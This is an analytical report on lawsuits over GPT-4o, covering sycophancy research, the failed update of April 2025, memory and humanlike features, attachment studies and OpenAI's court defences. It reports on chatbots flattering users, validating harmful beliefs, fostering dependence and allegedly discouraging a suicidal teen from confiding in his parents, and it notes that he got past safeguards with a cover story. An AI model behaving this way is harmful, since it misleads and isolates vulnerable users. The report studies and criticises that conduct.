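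Real human ratings show a small preference for validating replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of ratings. In one from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, people preferred the more validating reply 35.5% of the time and the less validating one 24.9% of the time, with no difference in the rest. That gap of 10.6 percentage points compares with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies, and 1.5 in a collection with raters from five countries. In many of these cases the user was right, so raters had good reason to prefer the validating reply.

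The exceptions are more worrying. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, while raters in the five-country collection slightly preferred the less validating reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when rating replies to their own messages than replies to someone else's. They did not test this, but ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up are rating replies to their own messages.

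Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how the effect grows during training. They chose 20 values likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained copies of a small Meta model with an AI judge that rewarded either the value or its opposite. The two groups differed in how often they agreed inappropriately by 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps and by 2.95 points after 1,000. The effect was steady but modest, and some values that the researchers picked at random reduced sycophancy.

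### The update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the failed update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days. In it, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which pushed the model towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a much fuller account, followed on 2 May 2025.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

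The worked example shows how that could happen. Suppose a second reward adds 0.25 to the score of any reply that corrects the user. This outweighs the 0.20 lean towards agreement, so training makes the model more honest. If the company then halves the weight of the second reward, it adds only 0.125, and training favours agreement even though raters like it no more than before.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

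| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no problem |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences between replies and usage | Users seemed to like it |
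| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model felt right in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these included a test for sycophancy. The A/B test was also a poor way to detect it, because people tend to like sycophantic replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, half of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

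OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, despite its own testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

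OpenAI acknowledged that, besides praising users excessively, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company recognised that this could endanger users' mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block future launches over problems with a model's personality, even when its metrics looked good.

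### What employees told The New York Times

In November 2025, The New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI narrowed many candidate updates down to a handful and tested those on users. The winner was a version known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

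Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language, but OpenAI released it anyway. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal review. The messages should have names and dates, which could show who raised the problem and whether the people who approved the release knew about it.

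OpenAI's explanation also omits the daily return rate, and mentions "usage patterns" only as one of the things its A/B tests measure. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had brought in an audience measurement company in early 2023, and by April 2025 the share of users returning daily or weekly was an important measure. Even if OpenAI did not train the model directly on return visits, choosing among finished candidates partly by how often people come back is another round of selection, which can favour flattery in the same way as the ratings do.

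OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company paid attention to whether users returned because it showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to". That is a reasonable use of the figure, but the figure does not distinguish people who came back for useful help from those who came back for praise. The pressure continued after the failed update, and in October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

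OpenAI described the version that replaced HH as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. After HH failed, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI deserves credit for withdrawing HH quickly, but hundreds of millions of people still had a model with a milder form of the same fault.

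Altman had received another sign of trouble before HH, in March 2025, when he and other OpenAI leaders got a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

The April episode is the best-documented case of what the plaintiffs allege. OpenAI and its employees agree that some staff had doubts about the model's manner and that the company released it anyway. But this happened eleven months after the launch, with a different version of GPT-4o, and two weeks after Adam Raine died. It makes it more believable that OpenAI made a similar decision in May 2024, but doesn't show that it did. OpenAI's explanation suggests that the launch version was less sycophantic than the April version, because the main reward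 signal had been holding sycophancy in check until then.

### What was known before May 2024

The general danger was already known. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy by 2022, three years before OpenAI's failed update.

In October 2023, seven months before GPT-4o launched, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants were sycophantic. To look for a cause, they examined the human ratings that Anthropic used for training. They described each pair of replies by 23 features, such as whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, and built a statistical model to predict which reply people would choose. The model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a far larger preference model trained on the same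 data. Other things being equal, people favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs.

This is close to OpenAI's own diagnosis of what went wrong in April 2025. OpenAI's specialists in training on human feedback very probably knew of the work, which also appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2024. That does not mean anyone applied it to GPT-4o or raised it with Altman.

In 2020, OpenAI employees also argued in memos and on Slack about emotional manipulation by Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's technology answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".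 In 2023, trouble with Microsoft's Bing chatbot prompted a similar discussion about manipulation at OpenAI.

Krueger's account is the clearest public statement by a named former employee that people inside OpenAI foresaw this kind of harm, but it concerns an older model and another company's app rather than GPT-4o.

In a post on 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". It didn't say when these discussions began, but they could have started before the launch, as outside testing had. If they did, records of them might contain the warning that the plaintiffs allege. OpenAI also said in the post that it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus.

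Even so, OpenAI had good reason to test GPT-4o for sycophancy before releasing it, and a competitor had already shown that this could be done.

### Whether GPT-4o was unusual

Sycophancy was common across the industry in 2025. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) compared replies from GPT-4o and seven models from other companies with existing human answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice. On average, the models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% of human answers, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60%.

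The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Where the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, the models took the writer's side in 42% of cases on average. Individual models ranged from 18% to 65%. GPT-4o, for instance, commended the good intentions of someone who had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. (GPT-4o was also the judge that scored replies in this study, though it agreed with human reviewers more than 83% of the time.)

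Cheng, Lee and colleagues later tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, Anthropic also found some sycophancy in every model except OpenAI's o3, according to TechBriefly (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tended to agree with apparently delusional users, especially in longer conversations.

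Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave eight of Google's Gemini models 350 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour and scored the replies for sycophancy from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, but the 2.5 generation was much more sycophantic. A company can evidently make a model more sycophantic with an update and then reverse the change.

But models can differ greatly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The failure rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate for every model, by between 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. Sycophancy was widespread, but by 2026 some companies had shown that a chatbot could largely avoid it.

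Rankings of individual models deserve some caution. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model in *Social Sycophancy*, but an earlier study ranked it the most sycophantic. Results can also depend on whether researchers use the ordinary chat interface or the developers' API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two, using 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 conflicts described from both sides. The difference matters for GPT-4o because the plaintiffs used ChatGPT itself. HH may well have been unusually sycophantic, but it was available for only a few days, and no outside researchers seem to have measured it.

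OpenAI's later models have a mixed record. In its report on the joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) said it had substantially reduced sycophancy in GPT-5 and published its first evaluations of the problem, 15 months after launching GPT-4o. In September 2026, a test called *FIGS* (2026) measured sycophancy over conversations of several turns. It recorded the most severe kind of failure in 50 of 390 samples for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 81 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 31 of 386 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol also gave way to user pressure in 178 samples, more than any other model in the test.

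*FIGS* also found that telling models to be factual reduced sycophancy in all of them but made them worse at offering validation where users deserved it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of failing to offer deserved validation rose from 0.9% to 25.5%. With the best prompt the researchers found, the rate stayed at or below 1.8% in all four models they tried it on.

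## Whether GPT-4o was built to seem human and create attachment

The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI designed five features to make users dependent: flattery, memory, humanlike empathy, replies that prolong a conversation, and constant availability. Later plaintiffs allege much the same.

The argument combines three claims: that GPT-4o seemed human, that OpenAI wanted people to become attached to it, and that OpenAI knew attachment could hurt them. A company could make a chatbot friendly without wanting anyone to depend on it, or want loyal users without realising that some would come to harm.

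### Memory

Memory lets ChatGPT carry facts from one conversation to the next. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the software developer Simon Willison got the chatbot to print its standing instructions, which described a tool called "bio". The model uses this tool to write notes about the user, which ChatGPT adds to the text the model reads in later conversations. If a note mentions a sick dog, the model can ask about the dog weeks later.

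The complaints appear to misdate this feature. The Raines say OpenAI introduced memory "through GPT-4o". Kristie Carrier's complaint, over the death of her 24-year-old daughter Alice, puts it in September 2024, as does Michael Lines's complaint. But OpenAI dates the first launch to April 2024. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI rolls out memory in ChatGPT for all paid users*, Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea had it by 29 April, two weeks before GPT-4o came out. (The September date may refer to a later, wider release.)

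A more powerful version, which drew on all of a user's past chats, arrived on 10 April 2025, the day before Adam Raine died. Stuff's *ChatGPT rolls out a major memory upgrade* (2025) reported that subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan would get it first and Plus subscribers "soon". Adam had a Plus subscription, according to his parents, so he probably used only the older system of saved notes.

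OpenAI says memory helps ChatGPT learn people's preferences, projects and constraints so that they don't have to start from scratch. The plaintiffs say GPT-4o used it to build a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" that kept users engaged. VentureBeat's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT with persistent memory and temporary chat* reported that, during early tests, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from storing sensitive information such as health details unless users asked. Carrier alleges that the feature stored her daughter Alice's medical history and suicidal thoughts. If so, either Alice asked ChatGPT to remember them or the safeguard failed. The saved notes, if they survive, could help show which happened.

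### Empathy in the first person

Chatbots write phrases like "I understand" because they have learned from human writing and from people who rated their replies. ChatGPT wrote this way before GPT-4o. Alice Carrier started using an older model in November 2023, and by March 2024 she was telling it about a breakup and her loneliness. It told her it was available whenever she needed "someone to talk to". Her mother's lawyers say she relied emotionally on ChatGPT in this period, even though she knew it was not sentient.

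They say its replies remained appropriate until OpenAI updated GPT-4o. They cite a November 2024 update, which OpenAI said made the model's writing "more natural, audience-aware, and tailored", and a January 2025 update that made it use more emoji. They infer that OpenAI wanted to deepen emotional bonds, although more natural writing also helps people draft letters. If their account is right, Alice's case is stronger evidence against the later updates than against the design OpenAI launched in May 2024.

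*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and three competitors, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, showed similar patterns of humanlike behaviour. More than half of each model's messages validated the user, and more than half used first-person pronouns. This suggests that OpenAI followed a common industry practice, though that practice may still have been dangerous.

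The complaints quote some replies that go well beyond politeness. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, called GPT-4o his "bestie", and he says it promised to be with him "forever and always". When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". If the quotations are accurate, they are good evidence that GPT-4o encouraged attachment, but they do not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to.

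### The voice in the demonstration

ChatGPT's older voice mode turned speech into text, had a model write an answer and converted the answer to audio. GPT-4o could take in and produce sound directly. OpenAI said the model responded in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. The company also said the new voice mode "senses and responds to your emotions" when the first users got access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode*.

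A human-sounding voice was central to OpenAI's publicity for the launch of GPT-4o. Axios (2024) reported that in the May demonstrations GPT-4o sang, told stories dramatically and helped calm someone nervous about giving a speech. It also complimented a researcher's outfit in what Fortune (2024) called a "flirtatious-sounding voice".

But the public could not use this voice at launch. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, recorded that on 16 May OpenAI added the notice "New Voice Mode coming soon" to its iPhone app. A small group of paying subscribers got the new voice mode at the end of July, and OpenAI hoped to give it to the rest by the fall.

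The Raines do not list voice among the harmful features, and the exchanges quoted in the three complaints appear to be typed. The demonstration is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's ambitions than of how these users came to harm. A lifelike voice also has ordinary uses, such as practising a language or helping people who find it hard to type.

### Follow-up questions and constant availability

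Follow-up questions are harder to date, because training can produce them without the company announcing a change. Lines says GPT-4o consistently ended its replies by asking him to say more, even as he described religious delusions. Carrier says it did the same with Alice, even when it gave her a crisis number. Both infer that OpenAI designed these questions to keep people talking.

Doctors and tutors ask follow-up questions too, and OpenAI's written rules required the model not to abandon a user who mentioned suicide. It can be hard to tell whether a question is meant to help the user or prolong the chat. In October 2025, OpenAI published an example of a good answer to a user who prefers talking to AI rather than people. The answer encourages the user to value human company, then asks what makes conversations with ChatGPT feel easier. That question might help someone reflect, but it also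 invites another message. Internal tests showing that OpenAI favoured such endings because they lengthened chats would be much better evidence of its purpose than the endings themselves.

ChatGPT has been available day and night since 2022, like most websites, which can help a person who is frightened at 3 a.m. and has nobody to call. The Raines' argument about the lack of limits is stronger. They say Adam used ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, often past 2 a.m. OpenAI already capped how much people could use GPT-4o, so it could have slowed a teenager's late-night sessions. By October 2025 it had added "gentle reminders" to take breaks.

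### Whether OpenAI wanted attachment

The complaints rely heavily on Altman's enthusiasm for *Her*, a 2013 film in which a lonely man falls in love with an AI. Carrier's lawyers say that in September 2023 Altman called the film "incredibly prophetic" and said it had "more than a little bit inspired" OpenAI. They treat this as an admission that GPT-4o's humanlike design was deliberate.

OpenAI probably made GPT-4o seem human on purpose, as the demonstration suggests. Altman could admire the idea of a talking computer in *Her* without wanting customers to fall in love with one. But the film is about that kind of attachment, so his remark about it makes it hard to argue that the possibility never occurred to him.

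Eli Wade-Scott, one of the Raines' lawyers, told PolitiFact that "we think" GPT-4o was "particularly aimed at becoming everybody's best friend". He was right to present this as a belief, because the plaintiffs have not quoted a design document that lists attachment as a goal.

There is much better evidence that OpenAI wanted people to return often than that it wanted them to become emotionally attached. That evidence includes its later target for daily use and how it chose the April 2025 update. But pursuing frequent use may produce attachment, which would be a serious design fault even if nobody intended it.

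Altman denied that engagement was the motive when he announced, on 14 October 2025, a version of ChatGPT whose personality would be closer to "what people liked about 4o". Defector's *Soon ChatGPT will be able to botch math problems and encourage self-harm* quotes him as saying it could "act like a friend", "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". SiliconANGLE (2025) explained "usage-maxxing" as optimising for engagement.

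Altman wrote his post 17 months after GPT-4o's launch and was describing a future product, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted in May 2024. Letting users choose is also only a partial safeguard, because a person lonely enough to become dependent on a chatbot is quite likely to want one that acts like a friend.

In November 2025, OpenAI said it could train and test warmth and agreeableness independently, so a model could be friendlier without becoming more agreeable, according to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025). The company did not say when it had learned to do this. If it already could in 2024, the plaintiffs could argue that a safer design was available.

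### What OpenAI knew about the risk

OpenAI's clearest early warning about attachment is in the GPT-4o system card of August 2024. OpenAI quoted "This is our last day together" as an example of the signs of attachment in early testing. It thought a humanlike voice might make people more likely to treat the model as a person.

OpenAI also said that users might form social relationships with the model that reduced "their need for human interaction". It thought this could help lonely people but might damage healthy relationships. It warned that a model that remembers details and completes tasks creates "both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence". The Raines make a similar allegation about the model's memory.

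The card came out after the launch, but it shows that OpenAI recognised the danger a month before Adam started using ChatGPT. This supports the argument that the company should have warned users.

Altman's later remarks fit this chronology. In August 2025 he said OpenAI had been closely tracking people's attachment to particular models "for the past year or so", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*. That period began at roughly the date of the system card. Barchart's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is very worried* reported that he also said OpenAI had been "aware of and thinking about" people who felt they had a relationship with ChatGPT.

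OpenAI carried out the research it had promised and published it with the MIT Media Lab in March 2025. It did not introduce standard tests for emotional reliance until that October, 14 months after the system card.

### How many users became attached

That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That share of users represents more than a million people a week, the same as its estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI cautioned that its estimate could change substantially because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. The rate may also have differed when GPT-4o was the default model.

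The figure covers only signs of unhealthy attachment. Many more people discuss their feelings with ChatGPT. Axios cited a Washington Post analysis that found around 10% of chats involved emotional subjects.

The protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o show how strong some users' attachments had become. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines what the protesters wrote. One, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said using the new model was "like meeting a new person". Many described GPT-4o as a steady source of support that did not judge them. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026, some users were trying to build their own copies using the version still available to developers.

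Protesters are not typical users, so their posts can't show how common these feelings were. These users seem to have been attached mainly to GPT-4o's way of writing, because they felt that someone had gone even though ChatGPT still had its memory feature and was available at all hours after the switch to GPT-5.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the first of the two studies, examined how people were already using ChatGPT. The researchers ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, affection or dependence. To protect privacy, no person read the chats. The researchers compared especially heavy users of the new voice mode with a random sample of its other users, and collected 4,076 survey responses.

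Most people rarely showed any of these signs. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users, most of the emotional conversations came from the top tenth, and a few people had them in more than half of their chats. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Most people's behaviour changed little over time, but a small group became more emotional and another became less so.

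The sample was limited to conversations in English and concentrated on voice, whereas the plaintiffs mostly typed. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, even though the new voice mode had begun as a mobile feature. The classifiers also make mistakes.

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial, which is better at identifying causes. It asked participants to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject. This made nine groups, averaging 109 people each.

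The trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. The table gives regression coefficients adjusted for starting scores, age, gender and time spent with the chatbot. Positive coefficients mean higher scores.

| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Contact with people (0–5) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text | −0.04 | No significant difference reported | −0.07 | −0.03 |
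| Engaging voice rather than text | −0.03 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal rather than open conversation | +0.03 | No significant difference reported | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day (not randomised) | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between groups are small, and dependence did not simply rise as the design became more human. People who talked to the engaging voice ended up slightly less dependent than those who typed. The text version also produced more emotional exchanges. Automated classifiers found empathy in about 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. This is relevant to the lawsuits because people evidently could have emotional conversations with GPT-4o by typing.

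If a humanlike design causes harm partly by making people talk for longer, however, adjusting for time removes some of the effect that the plaintiffs care about. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, 42% longer than the text group's 4.35 minutes. The advantages of voice also shrank or disappeared among people who used it more.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o made people better or worse off overall. Participants were slightly less lonely at the end but also saw less of other people, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. More than 60% of recruits did not finish, which could bias the results if people who disliked the chatbot, or liked it too much, were more likely to drop out. The trial first measured dependence after a week of use, so it could have missed an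 early rise.

The study also provides little evidence about use as heavy as Adam's. The participants' average age was about 40, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes a day. The Raines allege 3.7 hours a day, about eight times as much.

### Whether chatbots cause dependence or lonely people use them more

Both explanations are probably true to some extent. In ordinary use, most of the emotional signs that Phang and colleagues tracked appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers assigned participants to use voice, they found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. The most likely explanation for the gap in ordinary use is that people who wanted emotional contact chose voice.

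Loneliness does not easily explain the link with heavy use in the trial. People who spent longer with ChatGPT tended to see less of others by the end (a correlation of −0.217). Those who started out with less social contact did use it slightly more (−0.09), but they also tended to become a little more sociable during the month (−0.069). If starting levels of social contact were the only connection between heavy use and the later change, the expected correlation would be the product of the last two numbers:

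(−0.09) × (−0.069) ≈ +0.006

This is close to zero and in the wrong direction, so the result cannot be due to less sociable people using ChatGPT more. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT, so other causes remain possible. A breakup during the study, for example, could make someone see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT more. The link is also modest: squaring −0.217 gives 0.047, so time with the chatbot accounts for about 5% of the variation in how people's social contact changed.

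The trial did not test most of the features named in the complaints. Memory was on in both the text and voice groups, and the researchers did not vary follow-up questions or flattery. To test the Raines' theory more directly, they would have had to switch memory off for some participants or give some a version of GPT-4o that disagreed more.

The clearest experimental evidence is the finding by Cheng, Lee and colleagues that flattery increases people's trust in a chatbot and their willingness to return to it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that short videos presenting chatbots as companions led people to credit them with more emotional and mental abilities, and to some extent changed how much people relied on them. That makes OpenAI's launch demonstration more relevant, because publicity alone can affect how people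 treat a chatbot. But believing that a chatbot has feelings, or wanting to use it again, is very different from depending on it for months.

Research on companion apps addresses that kind of dependence more directly, but much of it is descriptive. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of 582 posts about mental health by Replika users, which found patterns of emotional dependence. The review suggests the risk is greater for people who use a chatbot intensively and have little other support. It presents its account of how design encourages attachment as conceptual analysis and does not claim that experiments have established which features predict dependence.

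## How OpenAI has answered in court and in public

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, three months after the Raines sued. Most of its defences concern what Adam told ChatGPT and how, according to OpenAI, he got round its safeguards and broke its terms of use. Its main reported reply to the claim that it rushed the launch is that GPT-4o passed mental-health testing before release.

OpenAI and Altman entered a general denial, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*. In California, a general denial disputes every material allegation in a complaint at once, so OpenAI has formally denied the Raines' account of the launch without having to give its own.

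### Whether ChatGPT caused the death

OpenAI argues that Adam's full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. It says ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*. It also says he told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts and other risk factors began several years before he first used it.

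The referrals are good evidence that some safeguards worked. But the Raines say OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If ChatGPT made exactly 100 referrals, each in reply to a different flagged message, 277 flagged messages (73%) received none. The real share could be lower, because OpenAI says there were "more than" 100 referrals, or higher, if some referrals answered unflagged messages. A referral also does not undo a harmful reply later in the same conversation. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his parents, which would have undermined its advice to turn to people he trusted.

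Adam's history makes it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT. But the chatbot may still have made an existing crisis worse, and the Raines need only show that its design was a substantial factor. OpenAI should also expect users with such a history, given how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT.

OpenAI also blames the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress", and says Adam told ChatGPT that people had ignored his cries for help. This argument could backfire with a jury, which may ask why OpenAI did not do more if his distress was obvious to the people around him and he was describing it to ChatGPT for hours a day.

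### The terms of use

OpenAI has a fallback in case the court finds that ChatGPT did contribute to the death. It argues that the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reported. The company relies on four of its terms:

- Users under 18 need the consent of a parent or guardian.
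- Users may not use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.
- Users may not bypass its safeguards.
- Users accept that they use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" and will not treat its output as their only source of factual information.

The third is the most relevant to what happened. The Raines themselves say that Adam easily got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character". OpenAI can fairly say that he misled the chatbot, but a safeguard that a 16-year-old can defeat with a simple cover story may be poorly designed.

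The ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm is hard to reconcile with the Model Spec, in which OpenAI told its models to keep talking to people who mention suicide. The ban makes more sense if it covers asking for help with self-harm rather than raising the subject. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, said OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Such conversations are also hard to call unforeseeable, because OpenAI had written rules for them and had outside testers try GPT-4o on the subject.

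The limit on liability has two weaknesses. California generally lets minors cancel contracts they have made, so OpenAI may struggle to hold Adam to it. The limit's wording also concerns factual information, while the Raines' main complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged and isolated their son. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that OpenAI makes a similar point about its FAQ page, which warns users to verify what ChatGPT tells them. Checking facts would not have protected Adam from being encouraged and isolated.

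### Section 230

OpenAI's broadest defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information provided by someone else. If a user posts a libel on a forum, for instance, the victim can sue the user but usually not the forum.

The protection covers only information from "another information content provider", which the law defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. OpenAI's own model wrote ChatGPT's replies. If that makes OpenAI even partly responsible for creating them, it is a content provider too and the protection should not apply.

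According to the law firm blog *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*, critics say that systems like ChatGPT author their text, while developers could answer that the systems work more like search engines or summarising tools because they draw on existing information to produce probable text. That comparison is reasonable when a user asks for a summary of a news article. It is much weaker when the reply tells a particular boy that his brother does not really know him, because nobody else wrote that sentence.

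OpenAI's other defences make a Section 230 defence harder to believe. The company credits its safeguards for the 100 referrals, but under Section 230 it would have to argue that ChatGPT's words came from someone else. Defendants can plead inconsistent defences, but a judge or jury may notice the conflict.

Courts also distinguish claims about other people's content from claims about a company's own design choices or failure to warn, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The allegation of a rushed launch falls mostly in the second group, because OpenAI chose the release date and the tests. OpenAI could reply that the claim is still about content, because its choices hurt Adam only through the words ChatGPT produced.

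OpenAI could still defend the case if the court denied it immunity under Section 230. According to Mondaq, companies in that position can argue that they owed the plaintiff no duty, that there was no injury the law recognises, or that they did not cause the injury.

### The mental-health testing

*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* describes the testing of GPT-4o only as "thorough". No public document appears to state the test's name or date, who ran it, what it involved or what counted as a pass.

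OpenAI may have meant the outside red teaming, which covered self-harm but continued after the launch, or its single-turn tests of self-harm requests. Neither could show how the model behaves after months of conversation.

The most favourable reading for OpenAI is that it tested GPT-4o for mental-health risks well before the final rush. The disputed week was for catastrophic-risk tests, so hurrying them need not have affected earlier work on self-harm. If OpenAI can prove this, it will have a strong reply to the claim that haste caused the harm.

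The claim of "thorough" testing is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's lack of standard tests for sycophancy, emotional reliance or delusions at the time. Any mental-health testing in 2024 therefore probably concentrated on suicide and self-harm and missed the slower harms that many plaintiffs describe. The original test report would settle much of this, and OpenAI will probably have to produce it if it relies on the testing at trial.

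Edelson called the answer "disturbing" and said OpenAI had "abjectly" ignored the family's evidence, beginning with "how GPT-4o was rushed to market without full testing". He said the ignored evidence also included the two changes to the Model Spec, ChatGPT's advice to Adam not to confide in his parents, and its responses in the last hours of Adam's life.

He is right that OpenAI has not publicly explained who set the launch date or whether Altman refused a request for more time. But the statement about testing is a reply, though a thin one, and a defendant does not have to present its evidence in an answer. If OpenAI did leave out the Model Spec, that is more surprising, because the published texts support the company on several points.

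### Arguments in later cases

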